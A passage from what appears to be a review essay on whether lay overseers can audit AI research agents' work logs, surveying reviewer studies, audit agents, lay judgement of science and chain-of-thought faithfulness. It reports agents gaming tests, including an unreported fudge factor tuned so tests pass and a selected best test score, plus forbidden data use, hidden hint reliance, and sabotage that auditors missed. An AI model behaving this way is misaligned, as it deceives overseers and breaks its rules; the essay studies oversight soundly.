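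A workshop or a checklist barely changes what experts find, which suggests that neither would bring a lay person up to expert level. Training might still help lay overseers, who have more to learn than a BMJ reviewer. The evidence also suggests that a project manager with only one expert available should choose someone who knows the kind of flaw the project is prone to.

### Errors in published code

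Journal reviewers usually read a paper without running anything. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) gave researchers the data and code, which is closer to auditing a work log. They divided 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results from a published social science paper, look for coding errors and propose two further checks of the findings. The errors were real, and the lead authors had found them earlier but not made them public.

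Human-only teams worked without AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT however they liked. AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT, and their members promised not to read the paper, the code or the data themselves.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the published results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them | 82 minutes | 93 minutes | 180 minutes |
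| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Ran at least one good further check | 94% | 94% | 57% |

A major error was one that could in principle affect the paper's conclusions, such as a mistake in how the code defined a variable. AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors.

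The teams missed 85% of the known errors on average, even with seven hours and access to the code. The study's regression estimates imply miss rates of roughly 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. Each team reported about 1.9 real errors and 0.7 that did not exist. The number of false reports did not differ significantly between the three types of team.

Of the teams, the AI-led ones were most like a lay overseer. Their members had research training but could not apply it to material they had promised not to read, so they relied on ChatGPT's account of it. They found about one-seventh as many major errors as human-only teams did.

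Those numbers probably overstate the problem for overseers today. The events took place between February and November 2024, and the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far weaker than current models. Brodeur and colleagues regard the AI-led results as a lower bound on what an automated system could do. Participants also became co-authors however they performed, so some may have put in little effort.

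The finding about AI assistance is harder to attribute to old models, because AI-assisted teams could do everything that human-only teams could, and could have ignored ChatGPT if it were merely useless. Brodeur and colleagues held focus groups afterwards, where members of AI-assisted teams said they gave ChatGPT small tasks, such as finding files, but kept control of the ideas. Participants also complained that it was overconfident. These comments don't establish why AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors, and participants already knew the main results when they spoke.

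### An hour with an AI-written paper

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers on the work of an automated researcher of the same name. A lead agent tests one hypothesis at a time by giving tasks to other agents, and a scientist can choose the next hypothesis. The system also includes audit agents, which answer a reviewer's questions about a work log and trace claims back to their evidence.

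For the test, an audit agent wrote a paper about a DiscoveryAgent project on predicting how mutations change the function of proteins. Language models then proposed 75 ways of misrepresenting the results. Queen and colleagues removed duplicates, easy errors and errors that reviewers could not be expected to find in the time available, which left 36 planted errors. Eight machine learning researchers each had one hour to review the paper as they would for a conference. Four, chosen at random, had only the paper and the code. They could search the code for keywords but could not use AI. The other four also had the work log and an audit agent.

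| | Paper and code | Paper, code, log and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four researchers without the log found one planted error between them. This is far below the 29% to 33% in the BMJ experiments, but the figures are not comparable because Queen and colleagues had removed the easy errors, and a reviewer with an hour to find 36 errors will run out of time. The reports that matched no planted error were not necessarily wrong, since a paper written by an AI may well have contained mistakes that nobody planted.

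The difference between the groups is large, but its cause is uncertain. One group had both the log and an AI audit agent, and the other had neither. Most researchers would now use an ordinary coding assistant, which might have closed much of the gap working from the paper and code alone. Each group also had only four people, and the tool's developers ran the test. Even if the log and the audit agent were useless, a random split would put the four best reviewers in the group that had them one time in 70.

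The reviewers' expertise mattered in at least one session. An audit agent reported a statistical inconsistency, and the participant disputed it, citing evidence in a figure. The agent then distinguished between the two quantities and withdrew the claim. A lay overseer would have found it harder to object and might have reported a false alarm. No lay people took part, so the size of that disadvantage is unknown.

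Even the experts with better tools missed nine in ten of the planted errors. If lay overseers with the same tools found two or three of the 36 errors, they would do almost as well as machine learning researchers, but their approval of the paper would still be weak evidence that it was sound.

### Why the organisation of a log matters

AI auditors do better with a log than with a paper alone, and Queen and colleagues found that they do better still when the log is well organised. The team studied three systems that had built programs to classify variable stars: DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos and a general coding agent. They took 50 claims from each system's final report and, in five separate trials per system, corrupted 25 of them, for example by raising a number, deleting a caveat or describing a validation that never took place. An auditor based on the model GPT-5.6 Sol then labelled each claim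 as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

They scored the auditor by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of corrupted claims that it flagged with the share of its flags that were right. The auditor scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's log, but 0.268 with the report alone. It scored 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent, also with the report alone.

Half the claims were corrupt, so an auditor that flagged every claim would score 0.67, and one that flagged 18% of them at random would score about 0.27. The auditor's low scores are therefore not evidence that it found a quarter of the errors by careful reading. It had little to go on without the log, and it earned no credit for labelling a claim uncertain.

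The auditor scored lower with the logs of Kosmos and the coding agent than with DiscoveryAgent's. The gap widened when Queen and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. They checked whether DiscoveryAgent's corrupted claims were just easier to spot, but the auditor still scored higher with DiscoveryAgent's logs on claims of similar difficulty.

They attribute the advantage to how DiscoveryAgent keeps its records. It files its work by round, with each round investigating one hypothesis, and then by task within the round. Every task has a readable summary, and each saved version of the code is labeled with the task that produced it. An auditor can trace a claim to the relevant task and see the code as it was at the time. Kosmos supplied 50 separate bundles of notebooks and other files. The coding agent left its logs, scripts, data and figures in a single unstructured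 working directory.

In the Kosmos report, Queen and colleagues had raised the reported share of the data that included a certain colour band from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true value was not in the dataset summary but in another file it referred to. For the coding agent, they had deleted a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose its model and to evaluate that model. All three auditors missed the deletion because the evidence was spread across separate experiments. The agent in the complaint-sorter example made the same mistake, but a single sentence in a short log revealed it.

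Both experiments tested only reports that contradict the record, so a score of 0.965 is not evidence that an auditor can recognise a bad design. The experts probably did poorly without the log more because of the volume of material than because they lacked knowledge. An audit agent could therefore help lay overseers too, at least in finding reports that contradict the record.

Audit agents also found two problems that nobody had planted. One was in the protein project, where DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data despite instructions to avoid it. Queen and colleagues used an audit agent to find the round where this happened, returned to an earlier version, blocked the source and reran the later rounds. A layperson could understand that violation once someone pointed it out.

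The other problem takes some biology to recognise. In a project on immune cells, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, genes that descend from copies of the same ancestral gene. It grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so all genes starting with "CD" counted as one family. A biologist knows that genes with similar names can be unrelated, but to an outsider the grouping looks reasonable.

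Even with the full record, however, reviewers can fail to detect flawed work. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors received complete research transcripts, some of which had been deliberately corrupted. They did not tell corrupted from sound work significantly better than chance.

### Which problems needed a physicist

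Counts of planted errors show little about the knowledge experts use to find errors. Nguyen (2026) recorded this knowledge in detail for one project in *Physics Is All You Need?*. Nguyen, a physicist, supervised a Claude coding agent over 12 working days and 57 sessions as it wrote CLAX-PT, about 2,100 lines of software that predict how galaxies cluster. The agent could test its output against CLASS-PT, an established program for the same calculation.

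Nguyen documented 15 problems. The agent solved ten by itself. Most of these were mistakes in copying formulas or following conventions, and they produced visibly wrong numbers in the tests. Nguyen helped the agent solve two more faster by noticing that results were the wrong size, which tests that compared only the shapes of curves did not reveal. The other three required a physicist's judgment.

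The mistake that wasted the most work was choosing a design that could not succeed. Sound waves in the early universe left a faint pattern in the spacing of galaxies, and the movement of matter has since blurred it. In maps based on galaxies' redshifts, the amount of blurring depends on the angle to the line of sight, but the agent chose a design that assumed equal blurring in every direction. It spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients within that design, and each change improved one output and made another worse. The outputs were off by 8% to 86%.

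Nguyen asked the agent to consider whether the design could represent the physics at all, without saying what was wrong. The agent defended its design and kept adjusting it. It changed course only after Nguyen told it that the blurring depends on direction. It then carried out Nguyen's redesign in a single session, and the errors fell to 1–2%.

Two of the nine outputs were still slightly off. The agent multiplied one term in a formula by a number, tried values between 0 and 1, and settled on 0.27, which brought all nine within 1% of the reference. Every test passed. Nguyen's rules had banned such fudge factors from the start, but the agent treated the number as an ordinary free parameter and did not report it as a violation. Nguyen asked whether the number corresponded to anything in the theory or came from CLASS-PT, and the agent confirmed that it did neither.

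Nguyen rejected the number and then identified the correct formula, which took three lines of code and no tuning. These were the second and third problems that needed a physicist. If the number had stayed, the software would have matched the reference for the cosmological values used in the tests but given wrong predictions for others.

This is a single project, and Nguyen both made the interventions and judged which were essential. The development log did not record who proposed each fix, so Nguyen relied partly on memory. Nguyen also stepped in only when the agent was stuck, and observed no case in which the physicist's intuition led the work astray. The record therefore cannot show how often an expert's advice would have done harm.

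A non-expert could have flagged two of the three problems. Anyone can see without knowing physics that dozens of sessions have brought no steady improvement, and Nguyen now recommends calling in a human reviewer after five to ten such sessions. Asking where 0.27 came from takes little physics. The agent answered correctly once someone asked, so Nguyen suggests making it explain where a new parameter comes from whenever it introduces one. But a non-expert who flagged both problems would still have needed an expert to fix them. The general request to reconsider the design, which anyone could have made, had no effect until someone supplied the missing physics.

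## How well do people without expertise judge scientific claims?

People without training in a field can judge a scientific claim itself, by asking whether it is plausible and whether the study behind it was sound. They can also judge its source, by asking whether the person or system that made the claim deserves to be believed. Psychologists have tested how well lay people judge claims, mostly using findings about human behaviour. Philosophers, writing with human experts in mind, have asked how lay people should judge sources.

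### Guessing which findings will hold up

A finding replicates if researchers who repeat the study get the same result. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent social science findings would replicate. Other laboratories had already repeated all 27 studies, and 14 of the findings had replicated. Participants read a short description of each study in everyday language. Some also saw a measure of how strongly the original data supported the hypothesis, with a short explanation such as "moderate evidence".

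Participants were right 59% of the time when they saw only the description and 67% when they also saw the strength of the evidence. Someone who always predicted success would have been right 52% of the time. An unbiased judge of an even mix of sound and unsound findings would need a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.46 to reach 59% and 0.88 to reach 67%. The invented overseer who flags 60% of flawed logs and 30% of sound ones has a d′ of 0.78, between those two values.

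When participants were wrong, they tended to be too optimistic, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research*. An overseer with the same bias would let flawed work pass.

The group did better than its members. In a synopsis of an earlier version of the study, Bayesian Spectacles' *Preprint*, the researchers sorted the findings by how far participants agreed. Nine of the ten findings that most participants expected to replicate did so, and all four that most expected to fail did fail. Participants were split on the other 13, five of which replicated. The one finding of the ten that did not replicate sounds like common sense. It was that people feel worse after comparing themselves with someone everybody likes and respects.

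Hoogeveen and colleagues think participants relied on plausibility, which works because surprising findings in social science replicate less often. The improvement from 59% to 67% suggests that lay people can also use a one-line statistical summary if someone competent calculated it from sound data. In the complaint-sorter log, the agent would calculate the summary from the inflated 74%.

### Which flaws mock jurors notice

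Jurors in American courts often have to decide how much weight an expert's study deserves, so psychologists have tested whether they can recognise a bad one. *I Spy with My Little Eye* (McAuliff and Duckworth, 2010) describes a 2009 experiment by McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez in which people eligible for jury service read testimony about a study of how sexualised advertisements affect men. In the sound version of the study, researchers randomly assigned men to see either sexualised or ordinary advertisements. A woman then interviewed each man without knowing which kind he had seen.

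Other participants read a version with one of three flaws. In one version, every man saw sexualised advertisements, so there was no control group. Another had a confound, a second difference between the groups that could explain the result. One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements, and a different woman interviewed the rest. The third version allowed experimenter bias, because the interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen. Mock jurors rated the sound study higher than the one without a control group, but not significantly higher than the other two. None of the flaws changed their verdicts.

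McAuliff and Duckworth found the same pattern in a different case. They gave 223 people in southern California a 16-page summary of a child abuse trial. In it, an expert described a study in which 200 ten-year-olds had a medical check-up and then answered questions about it. The study was meant to show whether suggestive questions distort children's memories.

| Version of the study | What was wrong | Participants who recalled that fact | Average quality rating (1–7) |
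|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Nothing | – | 4.85 |
| No control group | Every child got suggestive questions | 93% | 3.77 |
| Confound | Suggestive questions covered minor details, neutral ones covered central details | 86% | 4.28 |
| Experimenter bias | The interviewer knew the expected result | 90% | 4.32 |

Only the study without a control group scored significantly below the sound one. Nearly everyone remembered the relevant fact, so inattention does not explain this. Participants knew that the interviewer had been told what to expect but did not see why it mattered. A lay reader of the complaint-sorter log can likewise read that the agent kept the setting with the best test score and not see why that matters.

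Lay people may have some ability to see these flaws. The average ratings for the confound and for experimenter bias also fell, by about half as much as the rating for the missing control group. The experiment was only large enough to detect a medium-sized effect, so it may have missed a smaller one.

Experience of weighing evidence does not seem to make up for a lack of research training. McAuliff and Duckworth cite a 2000 study in which judges decided whether to admit an expert's research as evidence. The judges admitted the sound version 17% of the time, the version without a control group 11%, the confounded version 17% and the version with experimenter bias 24%, and these differences were not significant. Lawyers in a later study were no better at spotting a missing control group. In another experiment, mock jurors responded to a missing control group only after an opposing expert criticised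 the study's method, and even then the difference was marginal.

All three flaws have counterparts in machine learning. If the agent had reported 74% accuracy without giving the starting figure, most readers would probably ask for it. If it had changed the settings and also added new training data, either could have caused the improvement, and the mock-juror results suggest that many readers would not object. Choosing a version by its test score is closer to the confound, because the reader has to work out how the score could rise without any real improvement.

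### What a doctorate adds

Research training in another field helps somewhat. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) compared lay people with people with doctorates, a rough stand-in for specialists from another field. Each of the four experiments, two with each group, had about 90 participants. They read short fictional criminal cases in which a lawyer cited a memory study, then rated their confidence in the study and the suspect's guilt on 100-point scales.

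Lay people and doctorate holders both trusted large studies more. In the first pair of experiments, raising the sample from about 10 people to about 1,000 increased lay people's confidence from 53 to 68 and doctorate holders' confidence from 43 to 70. Doctorate holders also trusted replications (62) and meta-analyses (64), which combine many studies, more than single studies (57). Lay people rated all three about the same, even though they had read a glossary explaining the terms and had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing.

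Sample size is a crude guide for readers who don't know how large a sample needs to be. The 500 complaints in the test data leave a standard error of two percentage points, which is a lot when the reported gain is three, but they look ample beside a study of ten people.

Neither group had more confidence in preregistered studies, whose researchers file their plans before starting. This may be reasonable. Wiechert and colleagues point out that a vague plan offers little protection, and cite evidence that preregistered studies in psychology do not necessarily replicate more often. Fujimura's agent also had to file its plans in advance, but an overseer would benefit only by comparing them with the experiments.

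Nothing about the memory study affected how guilty either group thought the suspect was. People who considered the research weak made the same decision as people who considered it strong. The cases were short and had no real consequences, so Wiechert and colleagues do not claim that real jurors behave this way. Still, an overseer's rating of a log's quality may be a poor predictor of whether they will approve the work.

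### Easy reading and broad conclusions

Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, gave lay people scientific arguments that varied in how easy they were to follow. Readers found the easier arguments more persuasive, and were more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to ask an expert after reading them.

The same thing happened with real articles. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes a study by Scharrer's team in which 73 Germans read articles on health questions, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure, and then advised an imaginary friend. Each article came from either the popular press or a publication for medical professionals. The popular articles made participants agree more with the claim and feel less need to consult an expert, although they rated both kinds as credible.

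One explanation is that readers mistake a simple text for a simple subject. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reports that warning readers that a subject is complex, or that a claim is controversial, weakens the effect without removing it. In the paper's own experiment, with 43 students who were convinced that humans cause climate change, easy texts had this effect only when they supported that belief. Texts that contradicted it seem to have reminded the students how little they knew.

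Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, found that animated summaries in plain language had a similar effect on 179 participants. Showing people a video about the bias beforehand did not help. Making reports harder to read may not help either, because some experiments have found that technical features such as references and details about methods make a text more credible to lay readers.

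These experiments measured agreement and confidence, not whether readers could tell true claims from false ones. They still matter for oversight, because an overseer who feels able to decide alone after reading the final report may never show the log to an expert. The final report is the easiest part of a work log and usually the part people read first.

Lay readers also interpret conclusions more broadly than specialists do. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) studied generics, which are general statements in the present tense without a word such as "some" or "most". An example is "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." In the study, 192 people with at most a bachelor's degree and 240 people with higher degrees, mostly in psychology or biomedicine, rated 18 conclusions from recent papers on five-point scales.

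| Group | How widely the conclusion applies, compared with lay ratings | How credible it is, compared with lay ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Participants with higher degrees in other subjects did not differ significantly from lay people, but there were few such participants, so it is unclear whether a chemist would read a machine learning conclusion more cautiously than a manager would.

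Changing a conclusion to the past tense ("statins reduced the risk") made psychologists narrow their reading by about half a point more than lay people did. Specialists tend to read the past tense as limiting the result to the people studied, and lay readers are less likely to notice this. A lay overseer may therefore read a claim as general when its author relied on such a signal to limit it.

Peters and colleagues also asked which wording best reports a significant result of medium size. Only 6% of human participants chose the bare generic, compared with 52% of ChatGPT-5's responses. DeepSeek, like most people, preferred "this study suggests". Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may write differently. But an agent with ChatGPT-5's preference would report that setting 7 improves accuracy, even though the log shows at most that version 7 scored higher on these 500 complaints.

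### Goldman's novice and two experts

When lay people cannot assess a claim, they can try to assess the person making it. Plato's Socrates wondered whether anyone but a doctor could tell a real doctor from an impostor. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a lay person's trust in an expert is necessarily blind, because the lay person lacks the expert's reasons. Alvin Goldman replies in *Experts* (2001) that a lay person can still have good reasons to think one expert has better grounds than another. His test case is a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree and has no time to become an expert.

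Goldman divides what experts say into exoteric statements, which a novice may be able to check, and esoteric ones, whose truth a novice can't judge. Some esoteric statements use vocabulary the novice doesn't know, but a novice can fully understand others and still be unable to tell whether they are true.

A non-expert reading the complaint-sorter log can see that the seventh score is 74.0, but can't judge whether 74% is a fair estimate of accuracy on new complaints, even though every word of that claim is familiar. A plain-language summary changes only the vocabulary, so readers may feel able to judge a claim that they still can't.

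Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals, interests and biases, and track records. Levy (2024) goes through all five in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* and argues that novices cannot apply them reliably when they most need them.

#### Arguments

Goldman thinks a novice can learn something from a dispute without fully following it. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered, the first probably knows more. He warns that speed and polish are weak signs of expertise, because coached witnesses have both. Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too.

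Polish is an even weaker sign of knowledge in a language model, which writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. The agent in Nguyen's physics project defended a design that could not have worked. Overseers also usually lack Goldman's second expert, because a work log comes with one report and nobody to argue against it.

#### Agreement

Having more experts on one side should be some evidence for that side, unless they simply adopt someone else's view. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are.

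Copies of one AI model come close to this. Suppose half of all logs are sound and a reviewer judges both sound and flawed logs correctly 80% of the time. The value of three approvals then depends on how independent the reviewers are.

| Who approves the log | Chance that it is sound |
|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% |
| Three copies that always give the same verdict | 80% |
| Three copies that give one shared verdict half the time and judge independently otherwise | 86% |
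| Three independent reviewers | 98% |

An overseer who reads "three reviewers approved" and assumes the reviewers were independent would estimate the risk of a flaw at about 2%, when it could be as high as 20%. The nine copies of Claude in Anthropic's April study also used a common forum, so they shared much of their information as well as their training.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that judging a claim by how many people believe it is often a bad idea, but rejects Goldman's principle that opinions add no weight if they are not independent. Coady has a point about people, who may have good reasons for choosing whose opinion to follow, so that their choice is a small endorsement of that person. This reason doesn't apply to copies of a model, because their agreement doesn't come from such a choice.

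Levy objects that scientists depend on one another all the time, and that only someone who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. Part of this is easier to judge when the reviewers are AIs, because the log's metadata can show which model each reviewer ran on. But the metadata will not show whether two different models learned the same mistake from the same sources.

#### Credentials

Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement because established experts certify that a trainee has mastered their methods. Levy replies that the novice must then decide which certifiers to trust, and that long-running disputes have well-qualified people on both sides.

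An agent's closest equivalent to a degree is a benchmark score or an independent tester's ranking, which covers only tasks that someone has found a way to score. Credentials are unreliable even for human reviewers, since Callaham and Tercier found that academic rank did not predict the quality of a reviewer's work.

#### Interests

A novice can discount an expert who profits from a particular answer. But Levy points out that climate sceptics and climate scientists accuse each other of financial motives, and that it takes inside knowledge to judge how much those motives distort each side's work.

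An agent's training and instructions can bias its work, even though it has no salary or reputation to protect. A non-expert can read in the log what the agent was instructed to maximise, then look for ways it could have raised its score without doing the work. What its training rewarded is harder to discover because it is not in the log. The company that sells the agent also has an interest in favourable results. Knowing about these influences is a reason to check a report more carefully, but it does not show where the report is wrong.

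#### Track record

Non-experts can sometimes check an expert's prediction without understanding how the expert made it. Levy accepts this but gives the example of a customer whose new brake pads work well. The customer can tell that the mechanic knows how to fit brake pads, but still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing.

Automated researchers have done best on work that a computer can check, such as code that runs or a score that a server confirms. That success may not carry over to deciding whether a question is worth asking or whether a small experiment supports a broad conclusion. It did not carry over for the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

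A company could build a more relevant record by having experts grade a random sample of an agent's earlier logs on the same kind of task. If they found flaws in 5 of 100 logs, the true rate would probably lie between 2% and 11%. A lay overseer could use that figure to decide how much checking the agent needs, but not to tell which later logs are flawed. The company would also have to repeat the grading whenever the developer replaced the model.

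#### Extending trust

Levy agrees that people use all five kinds of evidence and that these are the right kinds to use, but he argues that settling a real dispute with them takes expertise that novices lack. He compares the novice to an "epistemic trespasser", an expert who rules on questions in somebody else's field. If trained scientists are unreliable outside their own field, an untrained person judging that field's experts is unlikely to do better. In his view, the evidence helps people extend their trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, but people who start out trusting the wrong sources will extend that trust just as readily. He would try to improve whom people trust rather than look for a test that novices can apply alone.

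Levy's case is strongest for disputes that have lasted for years, in which skilled people work to mislead the public. He concedes that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony, and much of an overseer's work may involve these easier cases. An overseer also has a record against which to check the exoteric statements, which Goldman's novice often lacks. If an agent misquotes its own output file, the overseer can see without an outside authority that its reports are unreliable. But correct figures don't show that the method was sound. To trust the method, a lay overseer has to rely on someone who has examined the agent's methods before, which is the kind of borrowed trust Levy describes.

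### From everyday behaviour to technical logs

Lay people in these experiments responded to implausible claims, missing comparisons and very small samples. They responded weakly or not at all to confounds, to an interviewer who knew the expected result, and to the difference between a single study and a replication. A reader can spot a missing comparison by asking "compared with what?", but to object to a confound, they have to think of another explanation for the result. For a technical procedure, that usually requires knowing how such procedures go wrong.

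Plausibility is the cue least likely to remain useful when non-experts judge work logs. Everyone has years of experience with how people behave, but few have any sense of whether a change of settings should raise a program's accuracy by three points. Non-experts can still spot some impossible results, such as the planet that seemed to block more than 100% of a star's light. Their intuition may also help somewhat when an automated researcher studies something familiar, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users. But an overseer who relied on plausibility would tend to flag surprising results, including the real discoveries that make automated research valuable, and to miss errors that sound ordinary.

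The participants also had an easier task than an overseer in some respects. Researchers had chosen what the participants read, rewritten the findings in plain words or stated the flaw openly in a few pages of testimony. In a real log, the relevant fact may be one line among hundreds of commands, and the reader may already have seen the agent's favourable account of its work. Most overseers would therefore probably be less likely to pick up the relevant fact than the mock jurors, nine in ten of whom remembered it.

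In other respects an overseer is better placed than the mock jurors, who could not question the expert or ask for another experiment. An overseer who suspects that two things changed at once can have the agent repeat the run with only one of them changed, and may need no training to understand the result. But the overseer would first have to suspect the problem, and the mock jurors mostly did not.

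## Does reading an AI's reasoning help people find its mistakes?

Reading an agent's reasoning could give people the suspicion that the mock jurors lacked. In the complaint-sorter log, the clearest sign of the flaw is a sentence the agent wrote before acting: "Setting 7 has the best test score, so I will keep setting 7." Such a sentence helps an overseer only if the model writes down the actual reasons for its choice, the reader understands how the text relates to the model's behaviour, and that understanding helps the reader tell sound work from flawed work. Researchers have tested these conditions separately, mostly on short problems and not on research logs.

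### What reasoning text leaves out

Reasoning text is faithful if it reveals what influenced the model's answer. To measure this, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text includes the hint as a reason for the answer.

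In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models from 2025 and early 2026. Five kinds of written hint changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning text acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size made little difference.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to a second method |
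|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method first searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three models, so it gave credit for any mention of the professor. Claude instead judged whether the argument depended on the professor's opinion. The large gap in that row suggests that the texts often mentioned the professor but argued for the answer on other grounds. A reader of such a text would know about the hint but could easily conclude that it had not affected the answer.

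The models mentioned hints that involved breaking rules most often in their reasoning, and social pressure least often. If research agents behave the same way, which Young did not test, their reasoning would reveal the use of an answer key more reliably than a bias towards the result the user wanted.

Measured rates also depend heavily on the set-up. Young cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young measured a higher rate for DeepSeek-R1, 74.8%, perhaps because the hints were more explicit, the judge was more generous or the model had changed. In a part of the earlier study closer to an automated researcher's situation, training rewarded models for exploiting hints. The models then used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

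Even so, reasoning text reveals far more than final answers do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) used keywords to sort 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning text but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it mentioned the hint in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have seen no mention of the hint in 67% of cases, compared with 12% for someone who read both. For this reason, an overseer should ask for the full reasoning text. Many products don't show it, and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) points out that ordinary users have no established way to inspect it.

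A work log also records the commands an agent ran, so readers can compare them with its reasoning. These experiments lacked that safeguard because a multiple-choice answer leaves nothing to compare with the reasoning text. If the agent in the complaint-sorter example had never mentioned the test score, its script would still show that it scored all twelve versions on the test file.

### Which sentences matter to the model

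People may also misread reasoning text that omits nothing. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentences a model relied on to write a later one.

The researchers had two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 school mathematics problems, and split the reasoning texts into sentences. To test whether one sentence influenced a later one, they deleted only the earlier sentence and had the model write the later one again, with random variation switched off. They counted the deleted sentence as an influence only if the rewritten sentence meant something different. Another model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers discarded borderline cases.

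The researchers repeated this for many pairs of sentences, which gave them an answer key. In each of 50 questions, participants saw the problem, the reasoning text up to the target sentence, and four marked sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, they also saw how the target would have begun without the sentence that influenced it.

One problem asks how many metres James runs in a week if he runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model instead wrote a question about what to find first. One of the four options restates the problem, including the 60 metres, and looks like the obvious source, but the model wrote the same thing without it, presumably because the figure was also in the problem itself.

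The 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best scorers earned a bonus. The average score was 29%, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody reached 50%. Graduates in science and technology scored 28% and other graduates 30%. People who spent longer on a question did no better. On half the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct in only 40% of these cases. With Qwen-3's texts, participants scored 20.9%, worse than guessing, so their intuitions about what mattered were systematically wrong.

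This experiment tested whether people understand the model's process. Participants had no errors to find, because the models had solved every problem correctly. A reader who chose the sentence with the 60 metres may have understood the mathematics perfectly. Deleting a sentence is also a demanding way to measure its influence. A fact doesn't count as influential if the model could find it elsewhere, but a phrase counts fully even if it only changed the order in which the model tackled the problem.

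How much this matters depends on what an overseer wants from the text. They can check whether 0.20 times 20 is 4 without knowing what made the model write it. But to decide whether an agent picked a method on its merits or because the method scored well, they have to work out what caused the choice, and Levy and colleagues found people almost incapable of that even with school mathematics. An overseer with a technical background should not expect to do better.

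### Errors planted in reasoning

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, November 2025) tested whether people could detect errors in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 online workers saw one everyday moral situation, described in words and a picture, along with the AI's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reasoning contained either one planted error or no planted error. Participants then answered whether it contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

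| Reasoning | Share who reported an error | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| A necessary step was missing | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Two statements contradicted each other | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| A detail was invented | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The sensitivities (d′) follow from the percentages, with the share of clean reasoning that participants flagged as the false-alarm rate. For missing steps, participants were about as good as the hypothetical overseer whose d′ was 0.78. Readers can see a contradiction or an invented detail on the page, but they can notice a missing step only if they already know what should be there.

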